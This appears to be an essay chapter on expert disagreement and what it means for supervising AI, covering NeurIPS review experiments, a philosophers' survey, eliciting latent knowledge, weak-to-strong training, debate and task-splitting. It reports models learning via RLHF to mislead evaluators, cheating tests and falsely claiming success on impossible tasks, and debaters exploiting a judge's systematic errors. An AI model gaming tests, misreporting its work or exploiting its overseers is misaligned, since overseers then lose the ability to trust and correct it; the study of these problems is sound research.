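Even perfect records would not settle most arguments about strategy. As Tetlock puts it in the Long Now Foundation's summary, "there are no control groups in history". If a central bank raises interest rates and a recession follows, critics say the rise caused the recession, and defenders say things would have been worse without the rise. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the bank had left rates alone.

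Other people's reactions make this harder. If a general wins by attacking at night, the next enemy will post more guards, so advice to attack at night may stop working. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't change the weather.

Repetition helps to separate skill from luck, but by the usual statistical standards it takes roughly 150 to 200 independent yes-or-no decisions to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. A poker player makes that many decisions in a few evenings, while a prime minister may decide whether to go to war once or twice. Kahneman and Klein's optimism about warfare is therefore easier to accept for an officer who handles many similar skirmishes than for a government choosing whether to fight.

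### Two committees, one paper

Disagreements in frontier science are more likely to be resolved, because a new experiment can decide between theories. Until then, scientists have to judge which work is promising, and two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured how far they agree. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees, and the 2021 organisers repeated this on a larger scale. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

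| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected share if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its reviews with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021, close to the two French lawyers' 0.33 on difficult pairs. The 2021 figures count 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews as agreements. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

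Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and the rate of disagreement falls to 16.0% after excluding cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. But the committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so an outsider who saw only one committee's decision would have had good reason to think the question settled.

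Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score other reviewers share. They split each score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and her particular opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once scores are corrected for strictness, the shared part makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation. They call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice that all the reviewers have. They point out that two committees would agree perfectly, and still be wrong, if both accepted the papers with the most references.

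Citations provide a rough check on reviewers' scores. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range hides correlations. Citations also measure influence rather than truth. Still, reviewers have rejected some papers that proved important. Knowledge distillation, for example, is now a standard way to train a small model from a large one, but NeurIPS rejected the paper on it in 2014, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that conferences should publish refutations.

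The disagreement does not seem unique to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that two committees at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The estimate comes from a statistical simulation, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Compared with the 2021 experiment, the simulation somewhat overstated how consistent committees are.

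All these figures concern whether a conference should accept a paper. That depends on whether the paper's results are correct, new and important, and reviewers may well agree more about correctness than about importance. The experiments therefore show how much scientists disagree about the value of new work, and only indirectly how much they disagree about what is true.

### What philosophers believe

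Bourget and Chalmers (2023) measured philosophers' views directly in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In 2020, they invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) did. The table gives the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer or reject them all.

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| What makes an action right? | Good character (virtue ethics) 37%; duties and rules (deontology) 32%; good outcomes (consequentialism) 31% |
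| Are there moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) 62%; no (anti-realism) 26% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine every choice, 59%; yes, because they don't, 19%; no, 11% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%; take one box 31% |
| How should we interpret quantum mechanics? | Hidden variables 22%; many worlds 19%; collapse 17%; epistemic 13% |

In Newcomb's problem, an extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. An open box next to it holds a thousand dollars. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more than taking the closed box alone, but people who take only the closed box almost always leave much richer. Experts who favor taking one box and those who favor taking both know all the facts of the case, but they disagree about what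 makes a choice rational.

In quantum mechanics, the evidence fits several theories. Physicists agree on how to calculate the result of an experiment, and the main interpretations make the same or nearly the same predictions for experiments that are possible today. However, the survey shows only what philosophers think about these interpretations, and only about 550 of them answered.

About 80% of philosophers accept that there is an external world and that we can know about it. But where they disagree, eleven years of argument seems to have brought little convergence. Among people who answered both this survey and one in 2009, support for most answers shifted by less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so some individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions. According to Cooper and colleagues, few of the big philosophical debates have ever been settled, although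 both sides often accept that the same arguments are important.

Bourget and Chalmers also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 70% said yes. If that majority is right, disagreement on a contested question does not show that anyone has made a mistake. A supervisor who disagrees with an AI system about Newcomb's problem couldn't conclude from the disagreement alone that either of them had reasoned badly.

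### Whether there are moral experts

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong. If anyone is, an AI system might become one too, and people might have reason to defer to it.

Those who think so argue that moral judgement rests on facts and reasoning, and that people can get better at both. Someone who has worked on medical ethics for twenty years knows which arguments have failed and why. She notices when two of her judgements conflict, and she has had time to learn what the treatments do. Most people have done none of this. Such work would help in almost any other subject, so it would be odd if it made her no more likely to be right than someone who had never thought about the question.

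Sceptics ask how anybody could tell who is a moral expert. A person who knows no meteorology can pick out a good forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather, but moral judgements can't be checked in this way. An outsider can only compare the supposed expert's verdicts with his own, so he will recognise as experts the people who already agree with him and learn nothing from those who don't. Following the majority of specialists won't help much, since they divide almost evenly over the basic theories. Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee expertise either, because a defender of slavery could know all the arguments and reason consistently from a terrible premise.

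Defenders of moral expertise can reply that an outsider can check whether someone has her facts right and whether her principles are consistent. They can add that some moral views that once looked extreme, such as early opposition to slavery, now look right to almost everyone. But a sceptic will say that this only repeats the problem, because people today are judging those views by their own moral views.

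An important question is whether skill in moral argument makes someone's conclusions more likely to be true. It seems fairly clear that people can be experts in moral argument, and such people catch mistakes that others miss. Expertise in moral verdicts is much harder to establish. In the ordinary sense, it requires that there be moral facts, which a quarter of the philosophers in the survey doubt. Even if some people have this expertise, those who lack it may be unable to recognise it.

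People may not notice the same moral problems. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Most of these reviewers were machine-learning researchers rather than ethicists, so the result is weak evidence about moral experts. But it suggests that a supervisor who waits for reviewers to raise ethical concerns will miss many of them.

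### Hard cases

Suppose an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia has severe pneumonia, and her doctors disagree about whether to put her on a ventilator. They disagree partly in their forecasts of whether she would survive. Their disagreement also resembles one about strategy, because they will see only the outcome of the option they choose. They may also differ on whether extra months of life are worth the distress of treatment. And if she once wrote that she would refuse a ventilator but now seems content, they face a philosophical question about how far her earlier self can decide for her later one.

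A record of accurate prognoses is a good reason to trust one of these doctors on the patient's chances of survival, but not on whether the distress is worth it. On that question, her own values should probably count for more than any doctor's. The hospital still needs a decision by the evening, and a rule about who decides can provide one even if the doctors still disagree.

Forecasts over a week and over fifty years can both eventually be checked, but it is much easier to build an informative track record with one-week forecasts. A person who makes one yes-or-no forecast every week gets about 50 results a year. If she is right 60% of the time, she can show within three or four years that she is not just guessing, provided the forecasts are reasonably independent. A person who makes her first fifty-year forecast at 25 will be 75 when the result comes in. Success with weekly forecasts may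 not carry over to fifty-year ones, because the cues that help predict next week may not help predict the next half-century. For somebody who needs advice now, a fifty-year forecast is about as hard to check as a claim in philosophy, even though it has a definite answer.

Some disputes are only about words. Two biologists may disagree about whether viruses are alive while agreeing about everything viruses do. A simple test is to ban the word "alive". If they then have nothing left to argue about, they disagreed only about how to use the word, and no experiment or further expertise would help. Other disputes are partly about words. Philosophers who disagree about free will may mean different things by "free", but after dropping the word they may still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

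A single request for advice can involve nearly all of these reasons for disagreement. Suppose a government asks whether to adopt approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Cooper and colleagues use voting to show how one topic mixes different kinds of question. A mathematical proof can settle whether a list of requirements for a voting system is consistent, but which requirements a good system should meet is a conceptual question. In one of their examples, a voter likes candidates A and B, slightly prefers A, and hates C. Voting for both A and B would express her views best, but if she is confident that C will lose, she does better to vote for A alone.

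Estimating how many people would vote tactically like this requires a forecast, and predicting how parties would change their campaigns in response requires a judgement about strategy. Whether it is unfair to people who dislike tactical voting, or are bad at it, depends on values. Getting the mathematics right every time does not show that an adviser's judgement on fairness is good, but a reader who has just checked the proof may trust the rest of the answer too much. A supervisor can supervise better if the adviser separates the parts of its answer, because she can then check some of them and see which ones she is taking on trust.

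### Public controversy

A question can divide the public and still be settled among experts. Biologists agree that humans and apes share ancestors, although many people deny it. Few people have the time or training to assess the evidence, so they rely on others, and they don't all trust the same people. People may also doubt a factual claim because they dislike its consequences. Someone who opposes a carbon tax has a motive to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet, although they could consistently accept the science and reject the tax.

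The media can make a field look more divided than it is. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that programmes prefer experts who "project a lot of confidence" and can tell a powerful story, and that these experts forecast worse on average than cautious ones. Viewers who see two confident guests contradict each other may conclude that the whole field is divided. None of this is evidence against what the specialists believe. Specialists can agree and be wrong, as doctors were about stomach ulcers, but research on bacteria, rather than public doubt, exposed that mistake.

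In ethics, it is less clear what expert agreement would mean. Abortion and capital punishment are among the most bitterly disputed public questions in the United States, where more than half of the surveyed philosophers work. Yet 82% of those who answered considered abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. They may have found better arguments than the public has. But they also have similar backgrounds, and two thirds of the respondents accept or lean towards atheism, so they may have shared many values before considering any arguments. Without an independent check, we cannot tell these explanations apart from the survey alone. Specialists can also be divided where the public is not, because few other people have considered the question. Newcomb's problem, for example, has split philosophers for decades.

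## Why agreement with experts does not show that an AI tells the truth

Whenever experts are right, a model that tells the truth agrees with them, and so does a model that has only learned to predict what experts would say. Their answers can differ where experts are mistaken or divided. Tests built from settled questions contain few expert mistakes and no expert disagreements, so a high score on them does not show which kind of model a supervisor has. The difference may appear only when she asks about a contested question, where she can't check the answer.

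### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the distinction with an invented example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In some, a fake replaces the diamond and the video still looks perfect. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some way have registered the swap, and in this sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

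The owners want to ask the AI questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, so they add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer them. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates what the system has computed about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. People understand what happened in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers there and training favors neither. If the system later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

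An expert imitator is a human simulator that simulates a surgeon or a lawyer instead of a layperson. Its answers are better, but it still fails wherever the expert would. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to help the people who label the training cases understand more of what happens in the vault. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, and it would be wrong only about things that even they don't understand.

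It is unclear how often training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they find one plausible way it could fail. They grant that translating information the system already holds may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. But a system that predicts the world well probably predicts people well too, and a reporter could reuse that ability.

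### When the answer key is wrong

The two kinds of model get the same score only if the answer key has no errors. Suppose a key covers 1,000 two-option questions and 4% of its answers are wrong, about the rate in the earlier example of three unanimous experts. One model always gives the true answer, and the other always gives the experts' answer.

| | Matches on the 960 correct entries | Matches on the 40 wrong entries | Score | Answers that are true |
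|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully truthful model | 960 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Perfect expert imitator | 960 | 40 | 100% | 96% |

The imitator gets the higher score because it repeats the experts' mistakes. A model can score above 96% on this key only by repeating some of them, and one that scores 99% must have reproduced at least 30 of the 40 errors. If a developer trains a model on the key, each of the 40 wrong entries pushes it away from the truth and towards the experts' opinion.

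Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the vault, where the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator if people ever label a case wrongly. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn to translate, they think it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If it needs a billion, the rate might have to be about one in a billion. The physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench cases, which is far above both rates.

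The example overstates the imitator's advantage in one respect, because a model can copy an error on a new question only if it can predict the error. No model could predict that an expert will misread a question or click the wrong button. If 30 of the 40 errors are slips like these and the other ten come from a misconception that the whole field shares, then on new questions of the same kind the truthful model still scores 96%, but the imitator scores only 97%, because it predicts the misconception and not the slips. Training then favours imitation on just one question in a hundred. But these are the questions on which a truthful model would be most useful, since its answers could teach experts something they don't know. In the 1970s, for example, a model that correctly answered that bacteria cause stomach ulcers would have been marked wrong.

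Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to handle imperfect labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative. They could train a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken, or re-examine the few examples that most affect what the reporter learns. These measures would probably remove many errors, but the first two leave out questions on which people are unsure, so the reporter would again learn mainly from settled ones. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would still score equally well, so the original problem would remain.

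### When experts are split

Now suppose 60% of experts answer A and 40% answer B. A truthful model gives its own assessment of the evidence, which may favour A, favour B or be undecided. A model that imitates experts has no single expert answer to copy, so its answer depends on how developers trained it.

Suppose 60% of experts answer A and 40% answer B, and training rewards the model for matching one randomly chosen expert. The model does best by always answering A, which matches 60% of the time. Choosing A and B in the same proportions as the experts would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A truthful model with strong evidence for B would answer B and match only 40% of the time.

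If the model instead states a probability and training scores it against the chosen expert's answer, the imitator does best by saying that A has a 60% chance of being right. That number is the share of experts who choose A, though it looks like a judgement about A itself. Given the evidence, the probability that A is right could be 95% or 5%. A supervisor who sees "60%" can't tell whether the model weighed the evidence or estimated how many experts choose A.

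An imitator and an honest model will often give the same answer. If asked about Newcomb's problem, an imitator might recommend taking both boxes, the more popular choice among philosophers, or it might say that philosophers disagree. The second reply is true, and an honest model with no view of its own could give it too.

It is also less clear in ethics and philosophy what there is for a model to know and report. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to the "narrow" problem, in which the model is unambiguously wrong about something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Their distinction between what a model knows and what it reports applies easily to forecasts and most of frontier science, where there is usually a fact that a model could know and fail to report. If there are no moral facts, a model could still state the conclusion its own reasoning supports or repeat what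 ethicists say, but neither answer would be true.

### Expert answers in the training text

Before anyone supervises a language model, developers train it on text written largely by experts. If a supervisor who knows no surgery gets the model to answer surgical questions correctly, she may have supervised it well, or she may only have prompted it to repeat a textbook. The training text gives incompatible answers to contested questions and doesn't contain undiscovered facts, so in those cases the model may have nothing correct to repeat.

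The best-known experiment on weak-to-strong training, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran into this problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. Then they trained the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling. They measured what share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling the student closed. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

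The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
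| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as steps between supervisor and student |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the chatbot answers without the ratings: roughly 10–20 points more |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, which was not obvious in advance. But they did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task that RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. All three tasks also had an answer key, even for questions about ethics. Four of the 22 datasets come from an ethics benchmark that, for example, labels excuses as valid or invalid.

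Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. One of their two main reasons is that the student's training text probably contained the answers, or something close to them. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text included science questions like those in SciQ, one of their datasets. The text also included chess games by fairly strong players. The weak labels may therefore only have drawn out what the student had already learned from human writing. A superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, and could be harder to draw out.

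A small experiment tested this with models that recognise objects in photographs. The student had first learned from images without labels. Its supervisor, an older model called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of the test images, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 7.6 of the 18.3 points between them, or about 42%. This is good evidence that a student can surpass its supervisor's labels without having seen the answers before. But people agree fairly well about what is in a photograph, and the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen with theories that divide a field.

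Imitation is another concern. Large language models have had little training in predicting the mistakes of small ones, and when small models supervised larger ones, the larger the student, the less often it repeated its supervisor's errors. Future models may find human errors much easier to copy, because they will have learned from a vast record of what people say, including what they get wrong.

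Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor by repeating the verdict. The recovered gap fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the reward for confidence. In another test, they compared two equally accurate sets of labels. The student did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when it could reproduce the errors exactly. What a student learns therefore depends on how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are, as well as on how accurate her answers are. The shared misconceptions of a well-documented profession are probably among the easiest to predict.

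The researchers could identify the best time to stop training only by looking at the correct answers. When supervisor and student were far apart in ability, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best time would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end.

Later theoretical work supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's performance and concludes that, for the student to do well, its supervisor must already be accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This result is attractive because anyone can measure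 disagreement without an answer key, but a student that had moved away from the truth would also disagree with its supervisor. Only the assumptions rule this out, and they would be hard to confirm on a contested question.

### Looking right and being right

Raters can reward only answers that look right to them, so RLHF may widen the gap between how often answers look right and how often they are right. Researchers need an answer key to measure this gap.

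In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, to mimic the simple tests that people tend to write. They then asked people to judge the results without telling them whether a model had been through RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

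| | Stories, judgements of arguments | Stories, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements by people, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

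Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. After RLHF, the model that answered questions about stories gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented evidence that readers found convincing. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a person tried.

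This evidence is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. According to them, the reward model for the story questions never saw the stories, and the model being trained to answer those questions saw shortened passages that usually left out the information it needed. If so, it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

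The numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. There is also more recent evidence that models sometimes falsely claim success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Nobody can do these tasks, so any claim of success can be marked false.

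The story and programming tasks in Wen and colleagues' experiment had correct answers, so both sides of the dispute over it could argue from data. On a contested question, the only result would be that people approved of more answers after training, and a developer would naturally read this as progress.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. If reviewers catch nine out of ten arithmetic slips but only one out of ten unjustified assumptions, training that penalises whatever they reject will remove the slips much faster than the assumptions. The work may well improve overall, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts this will happen in AI-written research, where reviewers' judgement may be the only check available.

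### What imitation is worth and how to detect it

For most purposes, imitating good experts is very useful. If you live a day's travel from the nearest doctor, a model that reliably gives the advice a good doctor would give could save your life, even if it repeats the profession's mistakes. It may also do better than most individual doctors, because personal quirks cancel out when it predicts the typical view, as they did in the average of 17 law professors' grades.

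The experiments by Burns and colleagues also show that a model trained on imperfect labels doesn't have to repeat their errors. It can treat random errors as noise and draw on knowledge that its supervisor lacks. This is good reason to expect supervised models to be more accurate than their supervisors on many questions, but it doesn't show whether a model worked out the extra knowledge itself or learned it from the work of better experts in its training data.

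The most direct evidence would come from questions on which experts agreed and were wrong. Suppose a recheck of a 1,000-question answer key finds 40 errors, and a model's answers had differed from the key on 50 questions. If those differences were unrelated to the errors, about two of them should fall on wrong entries by chance. If 30 do, the model very probably had information that the experts who wrote the key lacked. A perfect imitator of those experts would have matched the key on every question. The recheck must cover all the questions, or a random sample, and not just those on which the model differed from the key. The corrections must also be missing from the model's training text, since otherwise the model may only be imitating the experts who made them. Results that researchers hold back until after the test are therefore especially valuable.

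Researchers could also train two copies of a model on economic questions, one with labels from economists who favour government spending in a recession and the other with labels from economists who oppose it. If each copy's answers to new questions match the views of the economists who labelled its training data, it has learned their opinions. If the two copies give similar answers despite their different labels, something other than the labels is shaping those answers. It might be knowledge of the economy or just whatever most economists have written.

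Examining the model's internal activity would be even better, if it worked. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small program that uses that activity to estimate whether the model's output is sound. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model, although the doubts about how they trained that model apply here too.

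Another idea is to make imitation harder during training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, on the theory that a direct translator would depend on that state more than a human simulator does. It also gives a counterexample, in which a simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers that a person would find plausible. On a question that divides economists, such a reporter might confidently give one school's answer one day and the other's the next, without using any of the system's information about the economy.

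## Debate and task-splitting when the judge must settle a disputed point

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is true may still be able to check a small part of it. Debate and task-splitting both depend on this. They replace a question that is too hard for her with smaller ones, and use her verdicts on those to decide the large one. This can work very well when the small questions have clear answers. But if experts disagree about the large question, they may also disagree about some of the small ones.

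### From a hard question to a small one

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. Debater A states a total, along with the sums of the first and second halves of the list. The judge checks that the two sums add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must also be wrong, so debater B picks that half and A has to split it again. After ten rounds they reach a single number, which the judge looks up. With ten additions and one lookup, she can catch a false total, provided that B finds the error every time.

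Experiments with people are less clear-cut. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters argued about a text that they could read and the judge could not. Judge and debaters took turns until the judge had heard enough, with a small penalty for each round to discourage her from going on too long. The software highlighted exact quotations, so she knew that those words were in the text. Like the single number in the sum, a highlighted quotation is something the judge can accept without trusting either debater.

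Other methods split the task without a debate. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI assistants on simpler parts of a task, then use them to help with the whole task. For example, a person who can't evaluate a long medical report might ask one assistant to check its statistics and another to check its references.

All these methods need somebody to judge the smallest parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a mathematical analysis, treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters can only query. Because the box returns one answer to each question, it cannot represent two qualified judges who would answer differently. The paper shows that debates of this kind can efficiently solve a problem only if the outcome isn't sensitive to too many separate parts of it. It also removes the need for debater B to find the flaw. B only needs to understand the argument well enough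 to pick parts that matter to the outcome.

Finding a flaw in an argument can be much harder than creating one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard subclaims, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. This happened in earlier experiments without anyone planning it. The paper proposes a protocol in which the opponent estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, instead of choosing one to challenge. On a contested question, even honest debaters may have the same problem, since the experts themselves haven't found the flaw in the other side's case.

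The judge also needs some ability of her own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions an earlier proposal that debate helps only judges above a minimum capability. It also reports that, when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly.

A more recent experiment suggests why. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did much less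 checking after seeing the criticism, which it treated as testimony.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five combinations, and they leave open whether it holds where no program can check the answer. If it does, that counts against using debate for ethical questions, because a judge can't test an objection to a moral principle the way she can test an objection to a program by running it.

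### When the small question is disputed too

The UK AI Security Institute's paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that experts will still dispute some parts of a hard research task however it is split. In its example, researchers must decide whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goal. Part of the evidence might be an experiment on a different model, which researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, so someone has to judge how relevant that experiment is to the new system. Two researchers can agree about everything the experiment measured and still disagree about how relevant it is. Misjudging its relevance could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

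A debate about raising the minimum wage may quickly come down to whether a study of restaurants in one region is any evidence about factories in another. The judge can't look this up. If two economists who have read the study would answer differently, the winner depends on which of them is judging.

In response to its own objection, the paper argues that splitting a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It leaves open how often this is true of the research it discusses. The argument is reasonable, but how much easier the parts need to be depends on how the method combines them.

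Suppose a judge would be right about a whole question 70% of the time. Suppose also that the question splits into ten parts, that she has to get all of them right, and that her errors are independent. If she is right about each part 95% of the time, she gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so splitting the question makes her less accurate. She needs to be right about each part at least 96.5% of the time to match her original 70%.

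Debate avoids this multiplication because the judge rules on only one part, but the debaters influence which part that is. If the judge is right 95% of the time about nine parts and 40% of the time about the tenth, her average is still an excellent-looking 89.5%. A debater with a false case will try to make the debate depend on the tenth part, where the judge does worse than chance. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Random errors are less dangerous because a debater can't plan to exploit them.

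Training gives debaters an incentive to find such weak points. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the rewards. A model trained on the judge's rewards alone learned to win them without solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking. Training two models to debate reduced reward hacking, but the researchers think debaters will also learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limiting speeches to 150 words or fewer prevented this exploitation, although it leaves a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

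Google DeepMind explains in a summary that the researchers chose mathematics because the answers were available, so they could measure whether debate worked. The researchers also caution that value judgements and questions of ambiguous correctness may behave differently. A debater can often point out an arithmetic mistake in a short speech, but may need more than that to explain what is wrong with a theory of justice.

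### Ten studies that share an assumption

A judge can get every part right and still combine them into the wrong conclusion. In a proof, the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but most contested questions depend on evidence that makes a conclusion more or less probable. The strength of the combined evidence then depends on how much the pieces overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical set of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave.

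Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ten studies support the claim, and each, taken alone, is strong enough to double the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, and the other nine add nothing to the first, the odds double only once and reach 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

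| How the ten studies overlap | Final odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Five pairs, each with its own assumption | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One assumption behind all ten | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A debate about any one of these studies would not reveal the problem, because each study may be sound on its own. The judge could correctly approve all ten and still be far too confident.

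Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shared assumption is true, in which case the studies are independent, and a 10% chance that it is false and they show nothing. If the results don't change your view of the assumption, the claim is about 95% likely to be true (0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%). The chance of being wrong is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high as for ten independent studies. An eleventh study of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance, but a good test of the assumption could.

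Some overlaps are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others come from the people or systems doing the work. Copies of one AI model share their training and may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may share a bias. A larger group of papers may also depend on a common assumption even when every pair looks unrelated. A supervisor could ask an AI system to select a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to add up, but she would then have to trust its selection. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, and the paper suggests borrowing such methods. The UK institute, AISI, lists the independence of evidence among the open problems it wants researched.

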